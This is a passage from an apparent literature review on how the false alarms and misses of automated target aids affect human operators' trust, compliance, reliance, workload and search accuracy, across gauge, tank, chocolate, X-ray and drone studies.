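On the gauge task, students did clearly worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone aid or no aid. The miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from no aid in accuracy or speed. Students accepted most true alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid but took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, which suggests that they cross-checked the gauge before answering. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms. The acceptance rates imply that they reported a failure on about 30% of all normal trials, compared with 18% for students with the miss-prone aid.

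Misses had no such effect on compliance. When the miss-prone aid did sound, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid.

The difference between 35% of false alarms and 5% of misses is partly due to the experiment's design. A missed failure stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds, so a student who overlooked it at first could still catch it. A student who accepted a false alarm could not change the answer, because each trial allowed only one response. On live video, false alarms are often easier to correct than misses, because a shed wrongly boxed as a target stays where it is, while a missed truck may drive away.

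The aids were also much worse at detecting targets than the students were. Students without an aid had a d' of 3.03, more than twice that of either unreliable aid, so an aid could offer them little except relief from watching. When imagery is poor, software can detect targets better than people, and then even an aid that makes many errors may help.

### Steering while the aid is silent

Dixon and colleagues measured steering only from the start of each trial until the gauge failed or the aid gave a false alarm, so the aid was always silent during the measurement. The average steering error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small. One had eight students and the other seven, after the experimenters excluded a student whose steering was far worse than the rest. Taken together, the two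 unreliable aids made steering significantly worse than having no aid.

Dixon and colleagues write that the perfect aid may have improved steering slightly, yet they report a higher steering error with it (131) than without any aid (98). They may have swapped the two numbers. Both are well below 182, so the comparison with the unreliable aids holds either way.

Neither the false-alarm-prone aid nor the perfect one ever missed a failure, so students could safely ignore the gauge while either aid was silent. Dixon and colleagues repeated the analysis on normal trials in which the aid stayed silent to the end, and students steered significantly worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the perfect one. They were evidently still looking at the gauge, which is inconsistent with the independence argument.

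The steering result also goes against the time account, in which false alarms take up time only after each alert. Measurement stopped when an alert sounded, so the 243 and the 182 exclude any steering that students lost while dealing with alerts. Because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times in 80 trials and the miss-prone aid only 8 times, the total load from the false alarms was probably higher than these figures show.

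Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses overall, because false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. They added that this pattern does not rule out a single underlying process. If people had one general level of trust and false alarms lowered it more than misses did, the effect of misses on compliance might have been too small to detect.

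### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The most mechanical is that the spoken alerts interrupted steering, since they grab attention and the false-alarm-prone aid produced far more of them than any other aid. However, every alert sounded at least 18 seconds before the next trial began, and steering counted only from the start of a trial. A single spoken word seems unlikely to disturb steering for that long.

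Another possible explanation is salience, or how noticeable an error is. People recognise a false alarm as soon as they check it, but they may discover a miss late or never. False alarms are also annoying. If people notice false alarms more than misses, they may come to see the aid as generally error-prone and stop distinguishing between its errors. In this experiment, though, students corrected 95% of the misses, so they must have noticed nearly all of them. False alarms could still have affected students differently because they were annoying.

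The last explanation is previewing: a student who expects an alert may look at the gauge beforehand to judge the alert faster when it comes. Dixon and colleagues doubted this because students with the false-alarm-prone aid decided more slowly than anyone else. But they might have been slower still without the early look, and previewing fits the timing better than interruption does. An alert came on nine trials out of ten, always within the same few seconds, and the steering measure covered exactly the period before it. If this explanation is right, the students were preparing for the next alert and did not distrust the aid's silence.

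Participants may also have had too little evidence that the absence of an alert meant there was no failure. The experimenters told them whether the aid tended toward false alarms or misses, but not that the false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure. Only 8 of the 80 trials with that aid passed without an alert, so they had few chances to learn this.

*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tests the salience explanation more directly. In its experiment, 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid, and both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. Compliance and reliance therefore differed much as Meyer's analysis predicts, which supports the idea that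 unequal salience had obscured the difference in earlier experiments.

The support is weaker than it first appears, because the students' answers alone show the same separation in the 2006 experiment. They accepted the aid's silence on 92% of normal trials when it was prone to false alarms and on 82% when it was prone to misses. The extra checking showed up in their steering. Someone who looks at a gauge, finds it normal and does nothing gives the same answer as someone who never looked, but has used more capacity. Reliance rates like those of Jackson and colleagues can therefore show which error makes people overrule a silent aid more often, but not which error makes them work harder during the silence.

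Wiczorek and colleagues also made the errors equally visible but got a different result. For the test they had outlined, they had 60 students look at blurred grids of nine digits and report whether each contained a 3. A red or green rectangle showed the aid's answer beforehand, and every trial ended with feedback. Some groups had an aid with a fixed negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.90 and a positive predictive value (PPV) of either 0.75 or 0.95. Other groups had an aid with a fixed PPV of 0.90 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95.

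The experimenters measured compliance and reliance by how much each verdict changed students' readiness to report a target, compared with trials without an aid. Changing NPV had no detectable effect on compliance. Changing PPV had a large effect on reliance. When a quarter of the red verdicts were wrong, students gave almost no weight to the green ones, although 90% of the green ones were correct. Response times followed the same pattern, but students' confidence ratings did not.

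Salience cannot explain this, since a green verdict was as visible as a red one and the feedback exposed both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear overlooking a target more than reporting one that is not there. Any doubt about the aid would then make them unwilling to accept an "all clear". With about 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of NPV on compliance. It also had no second task, so it shows a change in decisions but does not measure load.

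The two results are compatible because misses can reduce reliance more than false alarms do, even if false alarms also reduce it. Jackson and colleagues compared a false-alarm-prone aid with a miss-prone one, which shows which type of error reduces reliance more. Wiczorek and colleagues varied positive predictive value while keeping negative predictive value the same, which shows whether false alarms reduce reliance at all.

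In the experiment reported in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, 44 people did a flight task while using a signalling system that was 60% or 90% reliable. Trust partly explained the link between the system's reliability and how often people agreed with it, but it did not explain why people responded differently to systems prone to false alarms and systems prone to misses. The second finding is evidence against the idea that false alarms do their extra damage by lowering overall trust.

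Distrust can spread from one device to another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. In the same way, people who distrust an aid's alerts could easily come to distrust it when it gives no alert.

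### When more false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe found an advantage for an aid with more false alarms. Student pilots steered a cursor in the middle of the screen while a traffic display in the corner showed other aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to report any that would pass within three miles of their own. Twelve pilots had an aid with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve had one with a lower threshold, which gave four false alarms for every miss.

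Pilots with the lower-threshold aid did better on both tasks. Their average steering error was 245, against 274 with the balanced aid, and their d' for detecting conflicts was 3.38, against 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe attribute the better steering to greater reliance on the aid, which missed fewer conflicts and so let pilots stop checking the traffic display until an alert came.

This looks like the opposite of the gauge result because the two experiments changed the predictive values by very different amounts. In the gauge experiment, PPV was 1 with the miss-prone aid and 0.56 with the false-alarm-prone one. In the cockpit experiments, PPV hardly changed, because the lower threshold added hits as well as false alarms. The event counts for the simpler version of the alert show that PPV fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, while NPV rose from 0.71 to 0.82, so alerts were almost as trustworthy as before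 and silence was considerably more trustworthy. An operator who followed Meyer's analysis would have relied more, complied about as much, and had more attention left for steering.

The gain in detection is harder to explain, because the difference in sensitivity between the aids (d' of 1.33 and 1.54) is too small to account for a rise of about 1.5 in the pilots' d'. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots responded more slowly to the lower-threshold aid in some conditions, which gave each conflict more time to become obvious, but they call the size of the effect "somewhat unexplained". The comparison is also between separate experiments with different pilots, so differences between the pilots may explain some of the gain.

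There were also signs that spoken alerts interrupted steering. With the balanced aid, pilots steered equally well whether alerts were spoken or visual. With the lower-threshold aid, average steering error was slightly higher with spoken alerts (250) than with visual ones (239), though the difference was only marginally significant. Lowering the threshold also improved steering less when alerts were spoken, because the additional sounds used some of the attention freed by fewer misses.

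Lowering a threshold therefore has two opposing effects on a concurrent task, and the net effect depends on how many extra alarms it produces. About half the aircraft in these experiments were real conflicts. If only 10 in 1,000 were, the balanced aid would raise about 295 alarms and catch about eight conflicts, while the lower-threshold aid would raise about 474 and catch about nine. The pilot would deal with about 180 more alarms to find one more conflict, and PPV would be roughly 0.02 with either aid. Wickens and Colcombe advise against extending their result to aids with a PPV well below 0.5, where pilots may start to ignore alarms.

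The dissertation behind the article gives less support to a low threshold. In it, Colcombe concludes that higher false alarm rates worsened steering and reduced accuracy on a memory task. The dissertation reports four experiments and the article two, so their conclusions may rest on different comparisons. Either way, the article alone is weak evidence that extra false alarms reduce operators' load.

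### An aid that looks for targets

Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, used the two-task design with an aid that detected military targets in a drone simulator. The participant searched for the same targets in parallel with the aid, and the search was very difficult. They also varied which of the two tasks mattered more.

An aid with a reliability of only 0.6 improved performance here, whereas in the gauge experiment students did better without one. The most likely reason is that the unaided tasks differed in difficulty. A poor aid can help people who struggle to find a camouflaged vehicle, but people who can read a gauge almost perfectly do worse with one. A general minimum reliability, such as the 70% that pooled analyses suggest, will therefore be too high for some searches.

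Compliance and reliance explained only part of the effect of moving the threshold. Which task people put first mattered more with the miss-prone aid, presumably because it left more of the searching to them. Directing people's attention to the aided task lowered the joint performance of human and software when the aid was prone to false alarms. A 2005 report by the same three researchers, on a similar simulation, found that false alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did, according to Dixon and colleagues.

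That last result is notable because, on search time alone, misses should have disrupted the other task much more.

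## Search experiments in which the aid marks distractors

The gauge experiments had no distractors for an aid to mark. In other experiments, people searched a whole scene with an aid that marked the wrong object. Few of these experiments measured workload directly, so most of the evidence on load comes from how long people searched, where they looked and how many targets they found.

### Distractors that no aid has marked

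Distractors take up capacity even when no aid draws attention to them. Fox, Stephenson and colleagues simulated a warship's radar display in *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*. Twenty-nine people tracked two, four or six hostile objects and pressed a button whenever one entered or left a quarter of the screen. In half the conditions, the screen also showed about 500 to 1,000 friendly objects. The hostile objects were large, fast red circles, and the friendly ones were smaller, slower, and pink or magenta. In another task, people pressed a pedal when a hostile object vanished for a few seconds, as it might under radar jamming, and again when it returned.

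People took an average of 1,144 milliseconds to report a crossing with friendly objects on the screen, compared with 723 without them. The friendly objects also reduced accuracy from 88% to 83% on this task and from 96% to 80% on the pedal task. They made almost no difference to tracking efficiency when there were two hostile objects, but made a large difference when there were four or six.

The display showed every hostile object in red and no friendly ones in red, much as a perfect aid would. Even an aid that never made a mistake would therefore leave its operator with some load from distractors, as long as they stayed on the screen. All participants did the conditions without friendly objects first, so practice may have hidden part of the loss, or tiredness may have added to it.

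### Icons on houses and tanks without icons

Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, compared misses and false alarms in a search for tanks. The 140 participants (83 university students and 57 online workers) searched computer-generated pictures of grassland with trees and buildings, and clicked on every tank as quickly and accurately as possible, with no time limit. The aid put a tank icon above the objects it classified as tanks. For one group, it missed some tanks but never marked anything else, while for the other, it marked every tank but also marked houses.

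Each participant searched nine pictures with each of six versions of the aid, which were 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 100% reliable, and nine pictures with no aid. The table shows how many tanks and marked houses each set of nine pictures contained at three of the six reliability levels.

| Reliability | False-alarm-prone aid: tanks, all with icons | False-alarm-prone aid: houses with icons | Miss-prone aid: tanks with icons | Miss-prone aid: tanks without icons |
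|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 70% | 25 | 11 | 25 | 11 |
| 25% | 9 | 27 | 9 | 27 |

After each set, participants rated their trust in the aid, their workload on a scale from the NASA-TLX, and their remaining mental resources. The change in this last rating from one set to the next showed how draining they found the work.

People who used the false-alarm-prone aid were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people who used the miss-prone aid, and about twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. Even when only a fairly small share of its icons were on houses, they missed more tanks than they did with no aid. The miss-prone aid never made people less accurate than they were with no aid, even when it marked only a quarter of the tanks.

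Flagged distractors made these participants less accurate, while misses made them work harder. As the miss-prone aid got worse, people searched each picture for longer and reported more mental drain than the other group. As the false-alarm-prone aid got worse, people spent less time on each picture and reported less drain. Workload and trust ratings hardly differed between the two groups, so an experimenter who had collected only those ratings would have judged both kinds of error about equally harmful.

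People missed distant tanks more often than near ones, especially when icons also marked houses, and they accepted more of the icons above distant houses than above near ones. People have little to go on when they check the icon of a distant object, so they depend most on the aid where they are least able to correct it. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, reports that how reliable an aid must be before it helps also depends on whether people have to find a vehicle or identify its type.

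### Whether people gave up

Monfort and colleagues suspect that people with the aid prone to false alarms gave up. Faced with many wrong icons, they looked less carefully, overlooked real tanks and clicked on houses. The shorter searches, lower accuracy and smaller mental drain fit this explanation. Participants also had little reason to persist, since the online workers received $3 and the students course credit.

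However, the design itself could have produced some of this pattern, because marked houses replaced tanks instead of adding to them. With the worst false-alarm-prone aid, people had only nine tanks to click, three fewer per picture than with the perfect aid. If a click takes a second, they would spend three seconds less on each picture even if they searched just as carefully, and the average picture took only 11.8 seconds. The miss-prone group always had 36 tanks to click, so fewer clicks cannot explain any change in its search times.

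The number of tanks also affects accuracy. People miss rare targets disproportionately often, as *The message matters* explains. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, when 1% of cases had cancer, mammogram readers missed cancers that they found when 50% of cases did. In the tank experiment, tanks made up all of the marked objects in the best set and a quarter of them in the worst.

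A rational participant would also have become more selective about clicking. By Meyer's formula, if an icon is right a quarter of the time and a wrong click is as bad as a missed tank, the participant should click only when the object looks at least three times as likely to be a tank as not. Some distant tanks would not look that likely, so the participant would not click on them.

Monfort and colleagues measured wrong clicks as the share of clicks that landed on something other than a tank. This share increased partly because the less accurate aid marked more houses for each tank. Someone who clicked every tank and one in twenty marked houses would have about 1% wrong clicks with the 85% aid and 13% with the 25% aid, despite being equally careful with both.

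These explanations fit the least reliable aids best, but they do not explain why people did worse with a few wrong icons than with no aid. At 85% reliability, 30 of the 36 icons stood above tanks, and a rational participant would have accepted nearly all of them. The time spent checking icons does not explain the result either, because there was no time limit. The result is therefore the experiment's best evidence that a flagged distractor does harm beyond the seconds it takes to check. It is not conclusive, because Monfort and colleagues estimated the effect of reliability from all six levels together, so their estimate for fairly good aids depends partly on how people did with bad ones.

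The experiment also cannot show whether a marked house stops people from finding an unmarked tank elsewhere, because every tank shown to the false-alarm-prone group had an icon. When these participants missed a tank, they had either never checked its icon or had looked and decided it was not a tank.

Monfort and colleagues accept that soldiers would have stronger reasons to persist than students and online workers, but expect that persisting would tire soldiers over a long watch. Nothing blocked the view of the tanks, and each participant encountered only one kind of error. In harder scenes, where people cannot make up for misses by looking longer, Monfort and colleagues think misses might do more harm than false alarms. Participants also had no second task, so the longer searches did not take time from other work.

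### A mark in one place and a target in another

To test whether a wrong mark makes people miss a target elsewhere, an experiment has to put both in the same image. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, did this with pictures of chocolate. Each picture showed a mould of 81 bars, and in two thirds of them one bar had a small fault. Before each picture, a message from a simulated AI system classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty". People had five seconds to decide. Müller and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The error rates below are from the second, better controlled version, which had 30 participants.

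| What was in the picture | Message | Errors with message only | Errors with message and any box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with the box on it | Faulty | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault, with the box on an intact bar | Faulty | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault, no box | Okay | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, box on an intact bar | Faulty | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| No fault, no box | Okay | 2.8% | 2.2% |

When the message was right but the box was on an intact bar, people missed the fault 54% of the time, compared with 29% when they had only the message. Eye tracking helps to explain the difference. With the misplaced box, people looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6, and they looked at the fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Looking at the box took up much of the time they saved, so their response times hardly changed and would not alone have shown that they searched less.

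Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, describes this combined error as more harmful than a miss and a false alarm added together. Switching on the boxes raised the error rate by 24.8 percentage points for the combined error and by 7.8 points for misses, and lowered it by 2.8 points for false alarms. The changes for misses and false alarms were not statistically significant.

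But the comparison is uneven. In the message-only condition, people facing the combined error had just read, correctly, that the chocolate was faulty, whereas people facing a miss had read that it was okay. With the boxes switched on, people overlooked about as many faults after a misplaced box as after a miss with no box, and Müller and colleagues conclude that misplaced boxes were no worse than misses. In effect, the wrong box cancelled the benefit of a correct warning. An aid that only draws boxes gives no separate warning about the whole image, so a wrong box has no such benefit to cancel and may add much less than 25 points.

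People in this experiment also had a reason to stop looking when the aid boxed an intact bar. No mould had more than one fault, so the box suggested that the message was wrong and the mould had no fault. An operator who expects several trucks has less reason to conclude from a box around a shed that there are no trucks.

When there was no fault anywhere, people rejected the moulds about a second faster with a false box than without one, and no less accurately. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the pictures, in which nothing on an intact bar resembled a fault, so people could dismiss the box at a glance. A tank icon above a distant house takes longer to dismiss.

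Airport screeners also miss targets when the mark is in the wrong place. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 trained screeners on X-ray images of cabin baggage with an aid that marks possible explosives. The screeners found fewer knives when the aid marked a harmless area elsewhere in the bag. This experiment is closer to the problem of flagged distractors than the tank experiment is, because the missed object had no mark and the participants were professional screeners.

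In *Science Security* (2025), the newsletter of the Swiss security research centre CASRA, researchers recommend telling screeners to inspect the whole image after every alarm. This should protect against missing a knife, but it increases the time spent on each false alarm, which can then take as long as a miss.

Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, tested for a similar effect in three experiments, using a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a virtual-reality scene. People searched for a routine target, with or without a cue to its position, and for a rarer, more important target that never had a cue. Cues made the routine search more efficient, but people also followed wrong cues. They did so slightly more often when one cue gave the general direction and another gave the exact position. They also tended to miss the important target, although Warden describes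 this only as a trend.

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their study of specialists who read mammograms for breast cancer screening with software that marks suspicious areas. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. Errors could increase even when readers said they mistrusted the software.

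Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways the software could lead a reader to miss a cancer. Radiologists want to explain why each mark is there, which takes time and attention away from the rest of the image. If a correct mark sits among many obviously false ones, the reader may dismiss them all. This could also have happened in the tank experiment, where people missed tanks that had correct icons. Readers may also require stronger evidence before reporting a cancer in an unmarked area, on the reasonable assumption that good software would have marked anything serious.

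Even a reader who does not trust the software can lose time to false marks or dismiss a correct mark among them. Alberdi and colleagues therefore object to blaming such errors on complacency. They present both as plausible causes but do not measure how much each contributes.

A laboratory experiment with mammograms gives some support to the idea that marks interfere with the search. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, when they searched each image before the marks appeared than when the marks were there from the start.

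### How closely the distractor resembles the target

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested what happens when the aid leads people to a close copy of the target, which is harder to dismiss than an intact chocolate bar. Fifty-six students wore an augmented-reality headset and searched a room for one of 48 objects built from coloured blocks. Before each trial they studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They then searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or the picture itself, which stayed in view.

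For half of the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, the target was absent, and the room held an object that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to report the target absent. The experimenters had warned these students that the cues might be unreliable.

Students answered 89% of trials correctly with a correct arrow, compared with 65% with no cue. With a wrong arrow, they answered 13% correctly, and accuracy was almost the same with the map. They took longer to respond to wrong cues than to correct ones, so they may sometimes have noticed a difference, but they usually chose the look-alike anyway.

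When the picture stayed in view, accuracy fell less, from 80% to 43% (the article also gives the second figure as 57%). Nothing pointed to the look-alike on these trials, so they roughly show how often students would have mistaken it for the target on their own. On that basis, the arrow accounts for at least 30 percentage points of the errors and the resemblance for the rest. Memory may explain part of that difference, because students with the picture in view could compare it directly with the object. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, so the 13% figure comes from about 56 trials.

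A flagged distractor that looks convincingly like a target may add little to the operator's load, because the operator accepts it and moves on. One that is plainly not a target also adds little. Operators probably spend the most effort on distractors in between, which look enough like a target to need a careful check but not enough to accept straight away.

When engineers raise the aid's threshold, the remaining false alarms are the ones it scores as most like targets, and these may also be the hardest for a person to reject.

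Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with face recognition software, which scores the similarity of two photographs and declares a match above a threshold. They showed 801 untrained reviewers pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched, mixed with some true matches. Each reviewer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm. Reviewers did not have to search for anything, so the experiment isolates the difficulty of rejecting a false alarm.

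Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occur only at looser settings and 21% of those that remain at a strict setting. Their sensitivity (d') fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings, which organisations choose for security, make human review less effective.

With a stricter threshold, each false match is harder to reject, but there are so many fewer that reviewers accept fewer in total. In a million comparisons of different people, an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept about 9% of them let about 90 through. At one in 100,000, it produces 10 false matches, and reviewers who accept 21% let about two through.

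The choice of algorithm also mattered, although all four were about equally accurate by the usual technical measures. At the strict setting, reviewers' d' ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across algorithms, and the share of false matches they accepted varied nearly twofold. Two target aids with the same hit rate and false alarm rate could therefore put different loads on an operator if one aid's false alarms look more like targets to a person. The difference between the four algorithms is less certain than the number of reviewers suggests, because each algorithm contributed only three false matches at each setting. One or two unusually similar pairs of faces could account for much of it.

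The reviewers did not know what the algorithm had decided. In practice they usually would know, and Edakoth and colleagues expect that this could make them accept more false matches.

### Overruling a good aid

Operators can also make errors by overruling an aid that is more accurate than they are. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of subway passengers' bags. The aid drew a red rectangle around anything it detected and classified 70%, 80% or 90% of the images correctly, depending on the group. In one condition it labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe". In another it also used "Warning" and "Possible safe" when its confidence was lower.

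With the two labels, students had a higher d' than the aid alone at every reliability, though their advantage shrank from about 70% to 11% as the aid became more reliable. With the four labels and the 90% reliable aid, their d' was 1.87 and the aid's was 2.56, so they would have done better by following every verdict without looking.

The extra labels should have helped. In every 100 bags, the 90% aid labelled 16 as uncertain, and its best guess was right for 10 of these. A student who accepted the aid's answers for the other 84 bags and judged the 16 uncertain ones unaided would have beaten the aid by getting 11 of them right. The students evidently did not do this, or did it badly. Perhaps the uncertain labels also made them doubt the aid's other answers.

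Each reliability level had only six students, so one or two of them could have produced the drop. Zhou also excluded a student who was less accurate than the aid, which makes the other groups' advantage over it look larger. Nobody did the task without an aid, so the experiment cannot show how much the aid helped.

In interviews, students with the 70% aid said they felt they had to check every "Safe" bag carefully. With two labels, about one in six of those bags contained a forbidden item, so the checking was justified, but it also meant the aid saved them very little searching.

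## Simulated missions and trained operators

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers doing one or two simple tasks. Operators in the field handle more tasks for longer, know their targets better and have more at stake. Military laboratories have tested target aids in simulated missions that come closer to field conditions, though rarely in every respect. One of the most elaborate simulations used students, and the study with the most experienced operators did not measure workload.

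### A gunner who also operates a robot

The US Army once planned an armoured vehicle with a crew of three and a ground robot, but no separate robot operator. An earlier workload analysis had found that the gunner had the most spare capacity. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) tested how one person would manage both the gunner's and the robot operator's jobs with an unreliable target aid.

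Twenty-four university students trained for about two and a half hours. On each simulated 15-minute drive, they turned a camera through 360 degrees to find and shoot ten enemies, and reported ten civilians aloud. On a second screen, they used a robot to look for targets elsewhere. They also answered a spoken question every 33 seconds.

The aid showed the direction of enemies with an icon on a diagram of the vehicle and with a belt of eight vibrating motors. It never cued civilians. Because it gave the direction only to the nearest 45 degrees, the student had to turn the camera and search that part of the scene. A false alarm therefore led to a turn and a fruitless search, which takes longer than a glance at a box.

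Half the students had a false-alarm-prone aid, which cued all ten enemies but gave eight false alarms. The other half had a miss-prone aid, which gave no false alarms but cued only two of the ten enemies. The predictive values were the same as in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

| Average over three drives | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies found | 66% | 55% |
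| Civilians found | 36% | 49% |
| Robot's targets found | 77% | 76% |
| Spoken questions answered correctly | 78% | 83% |

Chen and Terrence report no significant overall difference between the aids on any of these measures, but the pattern fits Meyer's analysis in one respect. Since neither aid cued civilians, the number of civilians found indicates how much the students searched for themselves. They found fewer civilians with the aid that never missed an enemy, which suggests that they relied on it and looked elsewhere. With the miss-prone aid, they found more than half of the enemies although it cued only a fifth, so they must have searched on their own.

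Even perfect cues can reduce this kind of searching. In an earlier experiment in the same series, an aid that made no errors helped people find more enemies and do better at their other tasks. They also rated their workload lower, but they overlooked more civilians.

The robot task had three versions. In the easiest, the robot drove itself and the student watched its video. In the next, the student also examined still pictures from the robot. In the hardest, the student drove the robot with a joystick. Average NASA-TLX scores rose from 61 to 70 to 78. The type of aid affected these scores differently depending on the version, but Chen and Terrence do not discuss how. Nobody worked without an aid, so the experiment cannot show whether either aid reduced workload.

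When students drove the robot themselves, they found 77% of its targets with the false-alarm-prone aid and 64% with the miss-prone one, but when they examined still pictures, they found 64% with the first aid and 74% with the second. Chen and Terrence conclude that misses harm a concurrent task only when that task is hard. Difficulty alone, however, does not explain why false alarms should do more harm at a middle level of workload.

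### Attention control and the type of error

The averages don't show that different students did better with different aids. Before the experiment, the students had filled in a questionnaire about attention control, with items such as how easily they could alternate between two tasks. Students with high scores found more enemies with the miss-prone aid, and students with low scores found more with the false-alarm-prone aid. The robot task showed the same pattern.

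Chen and Terrence think that the high scorers relied on their own ability to handle several tasks. They ignored many alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid, so they missed enemies that it had correctly cued, but they kept searching when the miss-prone aid gave no alert. The low scorers followed the aid, which worked well when it cued every enemy and badly when it missed eight out of ten. If this explanation is right, some laboratory results on misses and false alarms may conflict because the participants differed in attention control.

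The evidence for this is weak. Each combination of aid and attention control had only about six students. Chen and Terrence report a similar interaction for civilians as statistically significant, but the test value they give corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. High and low scorers also reported similar trust in the aid, although the explanation implies that low scorers trusted it more.

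A later experiment gives only partial support. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny had people manage four ground robots with RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes. Its advice was 60% or 90% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The type of error affected how well people detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. But attention control mainly affected the secondary tasks of communication and watching gauges, whereas in the gunner experiment it had affected the main tasks.

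### Watching several drones

An operator who watches more than one drone has more to search and less time for each feed. In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (2003), Wickens, Dixon and Chang had 24 pilots fly one or two simulated drones. Adding the second drone made the pilots worse at flying the mission, finding ground targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. One might expect a target aid to help most in these conditions.

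Carretta, Patzek and colleagues (2009), in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles*, tested this with 18 civilian and military employees of a US Air Force base, a third of whom had some experience with drones. Participants watched one, two or four simulated five-minute drone videos at a time. Each video showed 250 parked vehicles, and participants had to click on the ten that were sport-utility vehicles with an open tailgate. With four videos, about three vehicles went by each second.

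One group had no aid. The other two had aids that drew the corners of a square around suspected targets. In each video, the better aid marked nine of the ten targets and two other vehicles, and the poorer one marked six targets and five other vehicles, giving PPVs of 0.82 and 0.55. The false marks were on ordinary vehicles, so the study also tested flagged distractors, though very few of them.

| | No aid | Poorer aid | Better aid |
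|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, one video | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Targets found, four videos | 91.5% | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), one video | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), four videos | 55 | 60 | 54 |

Going from one video to four raised workload about fivefold, while neither aid had a significant effect on workload or on the number of targets found. Each group had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Carretta and colleagues expected a better aid to reduce workload and used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. People with the better aid reported higher workload for a single video, but these tests could not have confirmed that increase.

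Part of the explanation is that people could hardly improve on 97.5%. If an operator alone finds a share *h* of the targets, and an aid marks a share *a* of them regardless of how hard they are for the operator, then the two together can find

h + a(1 − h).

The gain is largest when the operator misses many targets. Even an aid that misses 70% of targets could raise an operator's hit rate from 50% to 65%. For an operator who already finds 97.5%, the same aid would add less than one percentage point. This calculation assumes that the operator accepts every correct mark and searches the rest of the scene as carefully as they would without the aid.

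With four videos, people had more room to improve but did not. Someone who found 91.5% of targets unaided could have reached 99% with the better aid, but the group with that aid found 91.3%. They either missed some marked targets or searched less carefully for unmarked ones. Carretta and colleagues point out that people still had to scan all four videos to see the marks. A mark could appear and leave the screen while the operator was looking at another video. They suggest using sound or touch to direct attention, as the gunner's belt did.

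Another of their experiments measured people's false alarms without any aid. Twenty-four base employees looked for military targets in one-minute clips from a real drone while counting man-made objects. They found about 75% of targets however many videos they watched, but their false alarms rose from 1.4 with one video to 2.2 with two and 4.8 with four. This rise may come from the greater number of objects that could be mistaken for a target, rather than from busy operators being worse at rejecting distractors, because false alarms per video stayed nearly the same, at 1.4, 1.1 and 1.2.

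### Naval operators searching the sea floor

Trained operators may handle an aid's errors better because they know what the targets look like. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 36 serving US military personnel formally trained in undersea threat detection. The job involves searching sonar images of the sea floor, often while tired after a day of collecting them at sea.

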